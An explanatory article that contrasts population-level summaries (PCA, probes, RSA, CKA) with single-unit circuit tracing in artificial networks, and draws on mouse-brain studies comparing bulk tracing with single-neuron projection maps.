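# Population-level and single-unit analysis of neural network circuits

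## Units, populations and connections: the background

Population-level analysis and single-unit tracing are two ways of studying how a neural network computes. Population-level analysis pools the activity or connections of many units into one summary and interprets it. Single-unit tracing starts from one identified unit and finds which units drive it and which it drives. The contrast first arose in neuroscience, when researchers began to follow the fibres of single brain cells instead of labelling whole groups of cells together. Researchers now use both approaches on artificial networks, including the language models behind chatbots, and the two can give different accounts of the same network. An accurate summary of a thousand units can leave out which of them feed which others, and an exact list of one unit's connections may reveal little about what the thousand do together.

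### Artificial networks and the parts of a transformer

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one set of numbers into another. For example, it might turn the brightness values of an image's pixels into a score for each possible label. The network is made of many simple elements, and a unit is any element that a researcher can trace, by default a single artificial neuron. For any given input, each unit has one number, called its activation.

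To get the activation $h_j$ of unit $j$, the network multiplies the activation of each unit $i$ that feeds it by a fixed number, the weight $w_{ji}$ of that connection. It adds up the products together with a constant $b_j$, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone:

$$h_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i w_{ji}\,h_i + b_j\Big)$$

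Suppose a unit has no constant and two inputs, the first with an excitatory (positive) weight of 3 and the second with an inhibitory (negative) weight of −4. If the inputs are 2 and 1, the weighted sum is 6 − 4 = 2, and the unit's activation is 2. If the second input rises to 2, the sum falls to −2 and the activation is 0.

Units are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs are good. The weights then stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. Nobody picks the weights by hand, so what a network has learned has to be found by studying it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that people specify how such models learn but not what they learn.

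Most of today's language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds its output and from which every layer takes its input. Each token has its own copy of the stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the stream after the $i$-th block of the model as

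$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}, \qquad r^{(0)} = e$$

where $e$ is the embedding, $a^{(i)}$ the output of the block's attention heads and $m^{(i)}$ the output of its MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron). After the last block, a final matrix turns the stream into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next.

Attention heads move information between tokens. For the token at position $i$, a head divides its attention among the tokens up to that point, giving token $j$ a share $A_{ij}$. It multiplies each token's stream $x_j$ by a matrix $W_V$, adds the results in proportion to the shares, multiplies by a second matrix $W_O$, and adds the outcome to the stream at position $i$:

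$$W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

The two matrices are fixed after training, but the model recomputes the shares from the streams for every input, so the strength of the link between two positions varies from one sentence to the next.

An MLP layer works on each token separately. It multiplies the stream by an input matrix to get a set of hidden units, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. It then applies the nonlinearity to each hidden unit separately and multiplies the result by an output matrix to return to the stream's size. When researchers refer to the neurons of a language model, they usually mean these hidden units. Each has an input direction, the pattern in the stream that activates it, and an output direction, the pattern it adds to the stream when active.

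Two such neurons in different layers are not directly connected. The earlier one adds to the stream, and the later one responds to whatever part of the stream lies along its input direction. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that, because the stream is only a sum, multiplying the output weights of one layer by the input weights of any later layer gives the strength of the implicit connection, which they call a virtual weight. For two single neurons, it is the dot product of the earlier one's output direction with the later one's input direction. Many neurons share the stream. By their count, the layers before layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

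The coordinates of the residual stream are poor units of analysis because rotating them, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. An MLP's hidden units cannot be rotated this way because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately.

### Three things called connectivity

A claim that one unit "connects to" another is ambiguous. Sporns (2007) distinguishes three senses in the encyclopaedia article *Brain connectivity*. Anatomical connectivity is a physical link, such as a synapse between two nerve cells. Functional connectivity is a statistical dependence between the activity of two elements, such as a correlation. Effective connectivity is the causal influence of one element on another.

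Physical links, correlations and causal influences can each be written as a table with a row and a column for every element, but the three tables look different. The table of physical links is directed and mostly empty. The table of correlations is full, because one can correlate any two elements whether or not anything joins them, and it is symmetric, because a correlation has no direction. The table of causal influences is full but not symmetric.

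In an artificial network, weights play the role of synapses, and virtual weights play that role across the layers of a transformer. Researchers can read the exact value of every weight from a file, which anatomists cannot do for synapses, but it is still hard to know which weights matter.

Correlations between the firing of brain cells are easy to measure, but they can be mistaken for direct connections. Kobayashi and Shinomoto (2024), in *Inference of Monosynaptic Connections from Parallel Spike Trains*, review twenty years of attempts to infer such connections from recordings of firing. If an animal sees the same stimulus repeatedly, two cells that both respond to it will tend to fire together, and a histogram of their relative firing times will show a broad peak near zero even when no synapse joins them. One correction is to make a second histogram that compares the first cell's firing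 with the second cell's firing on a different trial, which preserves the effect of the stimulus but removes any direct effect of one cell on the other, and to subtract it from the original. A more rigorous test is to make one cell fire and record whether the voltage of the other changes, but experimenters can do this for only a few cells at once.

In artificial networks too, two units can be correlated without being connected. Suppose unit A feeds unit B with weight 2 and unit C with weight 3, B and C have no other inputs, and no weight joins them. B's activation is then always two thirds of C's, and the two correlate perfectly over any set of inputs on which A varies. Yet setting B to zero does not change C. Weights can also mislead, because even a strong connection contributes nothing on an input for which the sending unit is silent.

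Biologists have mapped all the neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and the connections between them, but He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) note that this map was not enough to describe how the nervous system produces the worm's behaviour. They argue that single neurons, population codes and wiring each supply something that the others do not.

### Population-level methods

The common forms of population-level analysis are these:

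- Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions along which a layer's activity varies most from input to input, and describes each input by its position along them.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from the activity of a whole layer.
- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) tabulates how much a population's activity differs between every pair of stimuli, and compares two populations by correlating their tables.
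- Centred kernel alignment (CKA) gives a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the similarities among inputs in one layer match the similarities among the same inputs in another.
- Ablation of a whole layer replaces the layer's output with a fixed value and measures how much the network's performance changes.

Some population-level methods are old. Barez and colleagues recount that in 1991 Elman used PCA to follow the hidden state of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) later introduced linear probes to examine what individual layers contribute. In its experiments, a linear boundary separated the classes better at each deeper layer.

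A successful probe shows that a layer contains certain information, but not that the network uses it. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) lists the method's correlational nature among the main criticisms of it. Probing can also be used to study individual neurons. In 2019, Dalvi and colleagues used the weights of a trained probe to identify the neurons that carried a concept.

RSA came to machine learning from neuroscience. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes the table RSA uses, the representational dissimilarity matrix, as square, with one row and one column per stimulus and zeros on the diagonal. Comparing two brains, or a brain and a model, unit by unit would require deciding which unit corresponds to which. *Representational geometry* points out that comparing their matrices avoids this decision.

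CKA works in a similar spirit, and *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) describes it as a particularly simple and widely used measure for artificial networks. Let $X$ and $Y$ contain the activity of two layers on the same inputs, one row per input and one column per unit, with every column shifted to average zero. The linear version, as in *System identification of neural systems* (2023), is

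$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Multiplying all of a layer's activity by a constant leaves the score unchanged, and so does rotating the layer's coordinates, according to *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025). Rotation is the case to notice. A rotation can mix every unit in a layer with every other, and CKA between the original layer and the scrambled one is still exactly 1.

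Sorted by Sporns's senses of connectivity, the analyses line up as follows.

| Analysis | What it measures | Between what |
|---|---|---|
| Reading weights or virtual weights | Physical link | Two units |
| PCA | Correlation | All the units of a layer |
| Linear probe | Correlation | A layer and a property of the input |
| RSA and CKA | Correlation | Two populations |
| Ablating a whole layer | Causal influence | The layer and the output |
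| Ablating one unit | Causal influence | The unit and the output, or another unit |

### The circuits proposal of 2020

Researchers studied single artificial neurons well before anyone systematically traced the connections between them. In 2015 and 2016, two groups inspected recurrent networks neuron by neuron and found some neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. In the essay *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed treating individual neurons, and even individual weights, as worthy of serious study, and spending thousands of hours tracing connections if necessary. Single-unit tracing in artificial networks began as a research programme with this essay. *Trading places*, an article in The Transmitter about the exchange of methods between neuroscience and machine learning, likens the idea to connectomics, the mapping of a brain's wiring.

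In the essay, Olah and colleagues make three claims that they call speculative. The first is that networks consist of features, which are directions in a layer's activity, often single neurons, and that people can study and understand these features. The second is that weights join features into circuits, and the third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Their glossary defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network whose nodes are neurons or directions and whose edges are the weights between them. In later usage, the word means, more narrowly, a small set of units and connections that carries out a given behaviour.

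Olah and colleagues' main example comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier. One of its early layers contains a family of neurons that respond to curved boundaries, each to a different orientation, together covering the full circle. Simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer feed them. The weights from one of these simple detectors to a full detector of the same orientation form a five-by-five grid, with one weight for each relative position in the image, and the strong positive weights lie along the shape of a curve. The weights from simple detectors of the opposite orientation are inhibitory. The weights therefore show that the full detector becomes active when the earlier layer detects short pieces of curve in the right places at the right angles. Olah and colleagues then set all the weights by hand according to this explanation, and the handmade version behaved much like the original,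 which is a more direct check than most population-level results have had.

A longer circuit spans four layers and detects dogs' heads. The network has separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right, and each pathway inhibits the other. A final set of neurons responds to heads facing either way.

Nobody had worked out the role of the curve detectors' many smaller weights, and Olah and colleagues described the evidence that circuits recur across networks as anecdotal in their essay. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They attribute this mixture to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. Such mixtures make circuits much harder to trace. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 different connections.

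The proposal did offer claims that an experiment could refute. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when they edit one of its weights. But these claims are narrow, since a true claim about a dozen neurons covers only a small part of the model.

Work on language models has since changed the definition of a circuit. For Arora and colleagues, edges represent causal influence between units and can differ from input to input, and the same neuron at two different tokens counts as two nodes. In Sporns's terms, these edges are effective connections, whereas the edges in the 2020 definition, which were weights, are anatomical ones. Unlike a weight, a claim of causal influence has to be tested, usually by ablation.

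### Ablation, faithfulness and completeness

Ablating a unit means replacing its activity with a fixed value and letting the rest of the network run as usual. Ablating a connection means fixing what one unit contributes to another. The simplest value is zero, but some units are rarely near zero on real text, so setting them to zero gives later layers input unlike anything that occurred in training. Mean ablation instead uses the unit's average activity over a dataset, which removes what the unit conveyed about the particular input but keeps its typical level.

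Testing a whole circuit requires a score $m$ for the behaviour in question. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, studied how a small language model matches verbs to subjects, and a suitable score there is how far the model prefers "are" to "is" after "The parents". Let $M$ be the full model and $C$ the circuit. Write $m(C)$ for the average score with everything outside the circuit ablated, $m(M\setminus C)$ for the average score with the circuit itself ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ for the average score with everything ablated. Then

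$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(M\setminus C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the full model scores 4.0 and scores 0.5 with everything ablated. The behaviour to account for is the difference, 3.5. If the circuit alone scores 3.3, its faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / 3.5 = 0.8. If the model without the circuit scores 1.2, completeness is (1.2 − 0.5) / 3.5 = 0.2. The circuit therefore preserves four fifths of the behaviour when run alone, and the rest of the model preserves one fifth.

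"Completeness" is an unlucky name, because lower is better. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

The two figures add up to one in this example by coincidence, and either can mislead without the other. Suppose a model has two separate pathways, either of which can produce the behaviour alone, and a researcher has found only one. Faithfulness is 1, which looks like total success, but completeness is also 1, because the undiscovered pathway still produces the behaviour when the known one is removed. If the behaviour needs both pathways, the same half-finished circuit scores 0 on both measures, so its completeness looks perfect.

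A circuit's size also matters, because the entire model, taken as its own circuit, has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0 but explains nothing. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) therefore also lists minimality as a criterion, which means that removing each component of the circuit should change the behaviour.

Papers differ in how they define and measure faithfulness and, especially, completeness. In the earlier definition of completeness, which the *Practical Review* credits to Wang and colleagues in 2022, a circuit is complete if it and the full model still behave alike when random parts of the circuit are ablated in both. Sampling too few of those parts can make the estimate unreliable, so *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) removes the whole circuit at once and measures how well the rest of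 the model performs. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) calculates both faithfulness and completeness from output probabilities and sets ablated neurons to zero. It reports a faithfulness of 0.95 for an 11-neuron circuit that promotes the word "eat" in a passage about a hungry character. A 0.95 from Marks and colleagues' formula, with mean ablation and a difference between two verb forms as the score, would measure something different.

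## What single-neuron tracing showed in the brain

A neuron in the brain sends its signals along a fibre called an axon, which can branch and end in several distant areas. Anatomists say the neuron projects to those areas, which they call its targets. When Kebschull, Garcia da Silva and colleagues (2016) published *High-throughput mapping of single neuron projections by sequencing of barcoded RNA*, the only systematic maps of connections between areas of the mouse brain came from bulk tracing, which labels a group of neurons at once and measures where the group's axons go.

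### The ambiguity of a bulk map

In a typical bulk experiment, a researcher injects one area of a mouse's brain with a virus that carries the gene for a fluorescent protein. Neurons near the injection site make the protein, which spreads along their axons. The researcher then images the brain and measures the fluorescence in every other area. An atlas combines many such injections, usually in different animals. The best known is the Allen Institute's, which cost more than $25 million, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Brain Maps With Unmatched Detail May Change Neuroscience* (2018).

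If neuron $i$ projects to area $j$ with strength $P_{ij}$, a bulk experiment measures only the total for each area:

$$b_j = \sum_i P_{ij}$$

Very different sets of neurons can have the same totals. Take 100 neurons and two target areas, A and B. In one brain, 50 of the neurons project only to A and the other 50 only to B, all with strength 1. In another brain, all 100 project to both areas, with strength 0.5 to each. The bulk signal is 50 in each area in both brains. Now silence every neuron that reaches A:

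| | Bulk signal in A | Bulk signal in B | Input left in A | Input left in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate neurons | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Shared neurons | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Silencing the neurons that project to area A removes only A's input if separate neurons project to A and B, but removes input to both areas if the same neurons project to both. The two kinds of brain also differ without any silencing, because shared neurons send A and B the same signals, while separate neurons can send them different ones.

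Mixtures also fit the same map. If 40 neurons project only to A, 40 only to B and 20 to both at half strength, each area still receives 50, and silencing the neurons that reach A removes a fifth of B's input. A better microscope would measure the totals more exactly, but it would not resolve the ambiguity, because different projection patterns can produce the same totals.

In Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Revolutionary method to map the brain at single-neuron resolution is successfully demonstrated*, Anthony Zador, whose laboratory developed one of the single-neuron methods, compares a bulk map to a list of all the countries one can fly to from an airport. A traveller cannot learn from the list which airline goes to Germany.

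### Two ways to trace single neurons

The older approach is to make a few neurons glow and follow each axon through the brain. Economo, Clack and colleagues (2016) describe a modern version in *A platform for brain-wide imaging and reconstruction of individual neurons*. They inject a mixture of two viruses. The first is heavily diluted and carries the gene for the enzyme Cre. The second is concentrated and carries the gene for a fluorescent protein that neurons make only if they also have Cre. Few neurons receive the first virus, but those that do also take up many copies of the second and glow brightly. In the motor cortex, this labels 10 to 50 neurons per brain.

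The researchers then make the brain transparent with a chemical solution and place it under a microscope with a built-in slicer. The microscope images the exposed tissue in overlapping blocks, the slicer removes part of the imaged tissue, and this repeats until no tissue remains. Software lines up the blocks by matching natural specks of fluorescence that appear in neighbouring blocks. This produces a single three-dimensional image of more than 5 trillion points, in which a person can follow each axon from the cell body to its tips.

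The labelling has to be sparse because some axons are less than 100 nanometres thick. Where two glowing axons cross too closely for the microscope to separate them, the person tracing them may be unable to tell which is which past the crossing. Labelling more neurons creates more of these crossings.

MAPseq, developed by Kebschull and colleagues, maps the projections of single neurons by sequencing RNA instead of following axons. The researchers inject a large collection of viruses, each carrying a random RNA sequence, or barcode, so that nearly every infected neuron gets its own barcode. The neuron makes many copies of its barcode, and an engineered protein carries them along the axon. About two days later, the researchers remove the brain, cut out the source area and the possible target areas, and sequence the RNA in each piece. If a barcode is abundant in the source area and also appears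 in target areas A and C, then one neuron projects to both. The number of copies in each target area measures the strength of the projection.

This works only if two neurons rarely share a barcode. A barcode has 30 letters of four kinds, which allows about $10^{18}$ sequences, though any actual collection of viruses contains far fewer. One later experiment used a collection with more than 8 million barcodes. Two hundred labelled neurons form 19,900 pairs. If all 8 million barcodes were equally common, the chance that at least one pair shared a barcode would be about 1 in 400.

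The first test was on the locus coeruleus, a small structure in the brain stem that supplies the cortex with noradrenaline. Earlier findings about its projections had seemed contradictory, and it was unclear whether its signal reached the whole cortex or only particular places. According to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, some neurons projected almost exclusively to one place, while others projected widely but weakly.

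### Neurons of the visual cortex

Han, Kebschull and colleagues (2018) used both methods in *The logic of single-cell projections from visual cortex* to study the mouse's primary visual cortex, or V1, which passes visual information to many other areas. Earlier work had suggested that many V1 neurons each send signals to a single target. Alternatively, neurons might branch to several areas, either at random or in particular combinations.

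For the fluorescent tracing, the researchers used electric pulses to insert the gene for a fluorescent protein into up to six neurons per mouse, and traced 71 neurons by hand. They discarded 28 that had a branch ending abruptly, because the protein might not have filled the whole axon, and five they had selected because they projected to the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex. Of the remaining 38, 31 were in V1 and seven were in neighbouring visual areas. MAPseq supplied another 553 neurons from four mice, for a total of 591. The paper describes these as neurons "in the mouse primary visual cortex", although the total includes the seven from neighbouring areas.

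Of the 31 traced V1 neurons, 30 projected out of V1, and together they reached 18 areas. Of these 30, 23 (77%) projected to more than one area, with a maximum of seven. The other seven neurons were dedicated, meaning each projected to a single area. Dedicated neurons supplied at most a quarter of the projections to any area, and none to most areas. This is much closer to the shared case in the 100-neuron example than to the separate one.

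MAPseq gave a lower figure, with 44% of neurons projecting to more than one area. This is consistent with the tracing results because Han and colleagues sequenced only six nearby visual areas, so a neuron that projected to one of these and to five areas elsewhere would count as having a single target. When they restricted the tracing data to the same six areas, the share of neurons with more than one target fell to 50%, and the projection patterns from the two methods did not differ significantly. The share of "dedicated" neurons therefore depends on how many areas researchers examine, and 44% is best read as a minimum for the share with more than one target.

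The same effect explains why earlier studies had found so few branching neurons. Those studies mostly used retrograde tracing, in which axon endings take up a dye and carry it back to the cell body. Researchers put a different dye into each of two areas and count the neurons that contain both. But usually under 10% of neurons project to any particular pair of areas, so a neuron with four targets is likely to contain only one dye, and appear to project to a single area, or to contain neither. Han and colleagues simulated this experiment on their MAPseq data and found a share of doubly labelled neurons similar to that in the earlier primate studies.

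To find out whether neurons favour particular combinations of target areas, they compared the data with a null model in which each neuron projects to each area independently. If half of all neurons project to A and half to B, the model predicts that a quarter project to both. They reckoned that if $n$ neurons are enough to estimate how often neurons reach single areas, about $n^2$ are needed to estimate pairs equally well, so they turned to MAPseq for a larger sample.

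The analysis left out any neuron that reached none of the six areas, so Han and colleagues had to infer the total number of neurons, $N$. Let $N_{\text{obs}}$ be the number that reached at least one area and $N_j$ the number that reached area $j$. If projections are independent, then

$$\frac{N_{\text{obs}}}{N} + \prod_{j=1}^{6}\left(1 - \frac{N_j}{N}\right) = 1$$

The first term is the share of neurons that reach at least one area, and the second is the share that reach none. Solving for $N$ gives the probability that a neuron reaches each area, $N_j/N$. These probabilities give the number of neurons the model predicts for each combination of areas.

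The six target areas are LM, AL, PM, AM, LI and RL. Six combinations of these areas differed significantly from the model's predictions after correction for the number of combinations tested. Four were more common than predicted and two were less common, although press accounts presented all six as preferred patterns.

- LM with AL was the most common combination, with 106 neurons against 55 expected.
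- PM with AM, and PM with LM and LI, had 13 neurons each, where the model predicted only three or four.
- PM with AM and RL was also over-represented, but very rare.
- PM with AL was under-represented, with 11 neurons against 32 expected.
- PM with LM was under-represented too, with 34 against 64.

Together the six combinations account for 73% of the neurons with several targets. The share following a preferred route is smaller, because the 73% includes the 45 neurons in the two combinations that are rarer than chance. Few neurons project to both PM and AL, which respond to different visual features and so might be expected to need different inputs.

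Han and colleagues interpret the combinations as evidence that V1 contains several subclasses of projecting neuron. They checked that randomly missed or spurious projections could not have produced the result. But the null model assumes that every neuron has the same chance of reaching a given area, and their tracing showed that for some areas the chance depends on where the neuron is in V1. Some of the departure from independence could therefore come from position rather than distinct subclasses. The finding that most V1 neurons have several targets is more secure because it does not depend on the null model.

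Tracing single neurons was much slower than MAPseq. The Transmitter's *New map reveals web of connections from single neurons* reports that tracing 31 V1 neurons took three years, or about ten neurons a year, while MAPseq took three weeks for 553 neurons, or more than 180 a week. However, tracing covered the whole brain, and MAPseq covered only six areas.

### Single-neuron maps against bulk maps

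If single-neuron tracing is accurate, adding up enough neurons should reproduce the bulk map. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2021) reconstructed 1,741 mouse neurons for *Morphological diversity of single neurons in molecularly defined cell types* and matched 1,354 of them with 163 bulk experiments in the same places. The combined projections of the single neurons agreed closely with the bulk results, with a few exceptions. But each neuron reached only a subset of the targets, so the bulk map did not show where individual neurons projected. In the cortical types they examined most closely, the subset was unrelated to the neuron's depth or the shape of its input branches.

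Later comparisons found larger discrepancies. In *Diverse and asymmetric patterns of single-neuron projectome in regulating interhemispheric connectivity*, Fei, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared the Allen atlas with 3,762 neurons from a set of 6,357 traced in the mouse's prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. All 3,762 belonged to a class whose axons connect areas of the cortex. For both the atlas and the traced neurons, they calculated the share of possible links between areas that was present.

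| Links from the prefrontal cortex | Bulk map | Single-neuron map |
|---|---|---|
| Within a hemisphere | 72.51% | 94.59% |
| Between hemispheres | 38.27% | 77.80% |

The bulk map lacked about half of the links between hemispheres that single-neuron tracing found. Fei and colleagues attribute this to the brightness threshold that bulk tracing needs to separate labelled axons from the background. A low threshold would count background as signal, but a high one excludes areas with only a few thin branches. Researchers can still find those branches by following each axon from its cell body.

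The bulk map also did not show how individual neurons differ. In that map, every region projected to some areas in both hemispheres and to others only in its own, and 13.9% of regions also projected to some areas only in the opposite hemisphere. Among 3,692 single neurons, 18.6% projected to one hemisphere only. Of those that projected to both, about a fifth reached some areas in both hemispheres and all their other targets only in the opposite one, a pattern that no region in the bulk map showed. Only 3.2% of all the neurons had perfectly symmetrical targets.

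Fei and colleagues then examined whether these details matter for brain activity. For a source region and a pair of matching areas in the two hemispheres, let $u_i$ be the set of source neurons that reach the area on their own side and $u_c$ the set that reach its counterpart on the other side. They define the heterogeneity of the projection as

$$1 - \frac{|u_i \cap u_c|}{\min(|u_i|,\,|u_c|)}$$

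In the earlier example, with A and B as the matching areas, heterogeneity is 1 if separate neurons reach each area and 0 if the same neurons reach both. In the 40–40–20 mixture, 60 neurons reach each area and 20 reach both, so heterogeneity is 1 − 20/60, or about 0.67. The bulk map is identical in all three cases.

In a simulated network, greater heterogeneity made the activity of matching areas less correlated, as expected if shared inputs drive them together. Fei and colleagues looked for the same relation in brain recordings from awake and sleeping mice. Across 31 pairs of matching areas, heterogeneity correlated with the similarity of the two areas' activity at −0.61. The strength of the direct connection between the areas, which a bulk map does measure, correlated with that similarity at only 0.22, which was not statistically significant.

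This is the best evidence here that the information lost in a bulk map affects how the brain works, but it is only a correlation across 31 pairs, and the heterogeneity figures come only from prefrontal neurons. Differences in wiring also do not always change population activity, since in some models different circuits produce the same population dynamics.

### Why bulk maps can contain false targets

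Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2025) found a discrepancy in the other direction. For their preprint *Integrated Classification of Cortical Cells and Quantitative Projectomic Mapping Unveil Organizational Principles*, they assembled 2,874 fully traced neurons from about 15 areas of the mouse cortex, taking roughly half of the neurons from public collections. For ten of these areas, they compared the single neurons' targets with those seen in earlier bulk injections. On average, the single neurons had 81% as many targets in the cortex and 75% as many in the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain.

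Some of the extra targets found by bulk tracing are probably errors. An injection can spill into a neighbouring area, so that the fluorescence includes that area's projections. For example, injections into one small area near the front of the cortex seemed to show projections to the visual cortex, but no traced neuron from the area went there. The claustrum, which lies just beneath this area, does project to the visual cortex and had probably taken up some of the virus. Virus injected near the midline of the brain can also spread into the opposite hemisphere.

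Axons that just pass through an area also produce false targets, because they glow as brightly as axons that end there. Wang and colleagues avoided this by counting an area as a target only if the axon both branched and ended in it.

Bulk injections also missed real targets when they covered only part of an area or did not label all of its cell types. For projections from the primary motor cortex to the thalamus, single-neuron tracing found 23% more targets than bulk injections did. Because false and missing targets partly cancel out, the two methods can find similar numbers of targets but disagree about which areas are connected. Across all the links that the bulk injections tested, including those where they found no connection, the two methods agreed on 77% within the cortex and 63% between the cortex and thalamus.

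Fei and colleagues found too few links in bulk maps, while Wang and colleagues found too many. This may be partly because the studies traced different numbers of neurons. The prefrontal study traced about 340 per source region and the other about 190 per area, and tracing more neurons can only add targets to a single-neuron map. The studies also covered different regions and used different rules for what counts as a target, so neither percentage is a general error rate for bulk tracing.

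### What the single-neuron maps leave out

*Massive Multiplexing of Spatially Resolved Single Neuron Projections with Axonal BARseq* reports that the mouse brain has over 70 million neurons, so even the largest of these samples is a tiny fraction of the whole. Some of the samples are also not random. Wang and colleagues chose neurons with clear labelling, and often picked out one type in advance because it was easy to recognise. That type is over-represented in some of their samples, and a rare type could be missing altogether.

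Weak branches are a problem for single-neuron methods too. Han and colleagues counted an area as a target of a traced neuron only if it contained at least a millimetre of the axon, and in MAPseq they required at least five copies of the barcode. These thresholds exclude noise but also some real projections. In Wang and colleagues' data, 7% of the targets within the cortex and 31% of those below it had less than a millimetre of axon per neuron.

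The most important gap for tracing a circuit is that these methods follow a neuron's output to an area but do not identify the cells that receive it. An axon that ends in LM could form synapses with any of a large number of neurons there, and Quanta Magazine noted in 2018 that MAPseq could not show which cells communicate with one another. The maps also do not show which neurons drive the traced one, so they provide only part of what single-unit tracing aims to find.

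## What aggregate analyses miss, and when they are enough

Bulk tracing measures only totals, so it leaves the wiring of a brain ambiguous. Researchers can read every activation and weight in an artificial network, but there are too many to interpret one by one, so they pool them and lose information in the same way. What they lose depends on whether they pool over units, token positions or inputs.

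### Rotations that similarity scores ignore

Take a network with two inputs and two linear units, meaning units without a nonlinearity. Unit 1 copies the first input, unit 2 copies the second, and the output reads only unit 1, so $y = h_1$. Now build a second network by rotating the units' activity by 45 degrees:

$$h_1' = \frac{h_1 - h_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad h_2' = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{\sqrt2}$$

Rotate the readout as well, so that the output becomes $y' = (h_1' + h_2')/\sqrt2$. Substituting the first two equations into this one gives $y' = h_1$. The two networks therefore have the same output for every input, but they respond differently to the removal of unit 1:

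| Input | Original units | Rotated units | Output of both | Original without unit 1 | Rotated without unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

On the input (1, 1), removing unit 1 destroys the original network's output but has no effect on the rotated network's. On (0, 1), removing unit 1 has no effect on the original network's output but raises the rotated network's from 0 to 0.5. Removing unit 2 never affects the original network's output, but it changes the rotated network's on all three inputs.

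RSA and CKA cannot detect any of this. The distance between the activity patterns for (1, 0) and (0, 1) is $\sqrt2$ in both networks, and the other two distances are both 1, so an RSA table of distances is identical for the two. (A table of correlations across units can change under rotation.) For CKA, *Geometric Stability* (2026) gives a one-line proof that rotations make no difference. Let $X$ hold a layer's activity, with one row per input, and let $Q$ be a rotation. Then

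$$(XQ)(XQ)^{\top} = XQQ^{\top}X^{\top} = XX^{\top}$$

Linear CKA depends only on $XX^{\top}$, the table of dot products between inputs.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how the weights of a two-layer linear network can change without affecting its output. If the first layer's weights are $W_1$ and the second layer's are $W_2$, replacing them with $QW_1$ and $W_2Q^{-1}$ leaves the output the same for any invertible matrix $Q$. The similarity table also stays the same when $Q$ is a rotation, but other choices of $Q$ can change it drastically. In one example, the hidden-layer patterns form the shape of an elephant while the network still places every item correctly in a hierarchy. Similarity scores can therefore be high for networks with different wiring and low for networks that compute the same function.

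Braun and colleagues also found that the similarity table is trustworthy when the weights are as small as the task allows, because the training data then determine it completely. The table must also reflect the task in networks that tolerate noise in their weights, but not necessarily in networks that tolerate noisy inputs. Even with the smallest possible weights, however, the training data determine the hidden units only up to a rotation or reflection, so the most informative table possible would not show which unit the output reads.

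The rotation example is less applicable to most artificial neurons because they have a nonlinearity. Rotating the activity of ReLU units usually produces negative numbers, and ReLU activations cannot be negative, so one trained layer cannot simply be a rotated copy of another. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues further that, on sufficiently hard tasks, a good linear match between two networks implies that their privileged axes also match. These axes are the coordinates that the architecture singles out, such as the individual neurons of an MLP layer. If that holds for large trained networks, population comparisons reveal more about units than the rotation example suggests, though they would still show only what the units respond to, not which later units they drive. The rotation example applies in full to the residual stream, which has no privileged axes.

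*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared full language models with the same models restricted to an extracted circuit. The median CKA between their residual streams was at least 0.93, and at least 0.98 for models of up to a billion parameters. The paper takes this as evidence that the circuits preserve the model's geometry. The result also shows how little CKA can change when every connection outside the circuit is disabled.

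### Contributions that cancel

Suppose unit A adds 2 to the input of a later unit C, and unit B subtracts 2. Their contributions cancel, so ablating A and B together leaves C unchanged. An analyst who tests them only as a group will conclude that they have no influence on C. But ablating A alone lowers C's input by 2, and ablating B alone raises it by 2.

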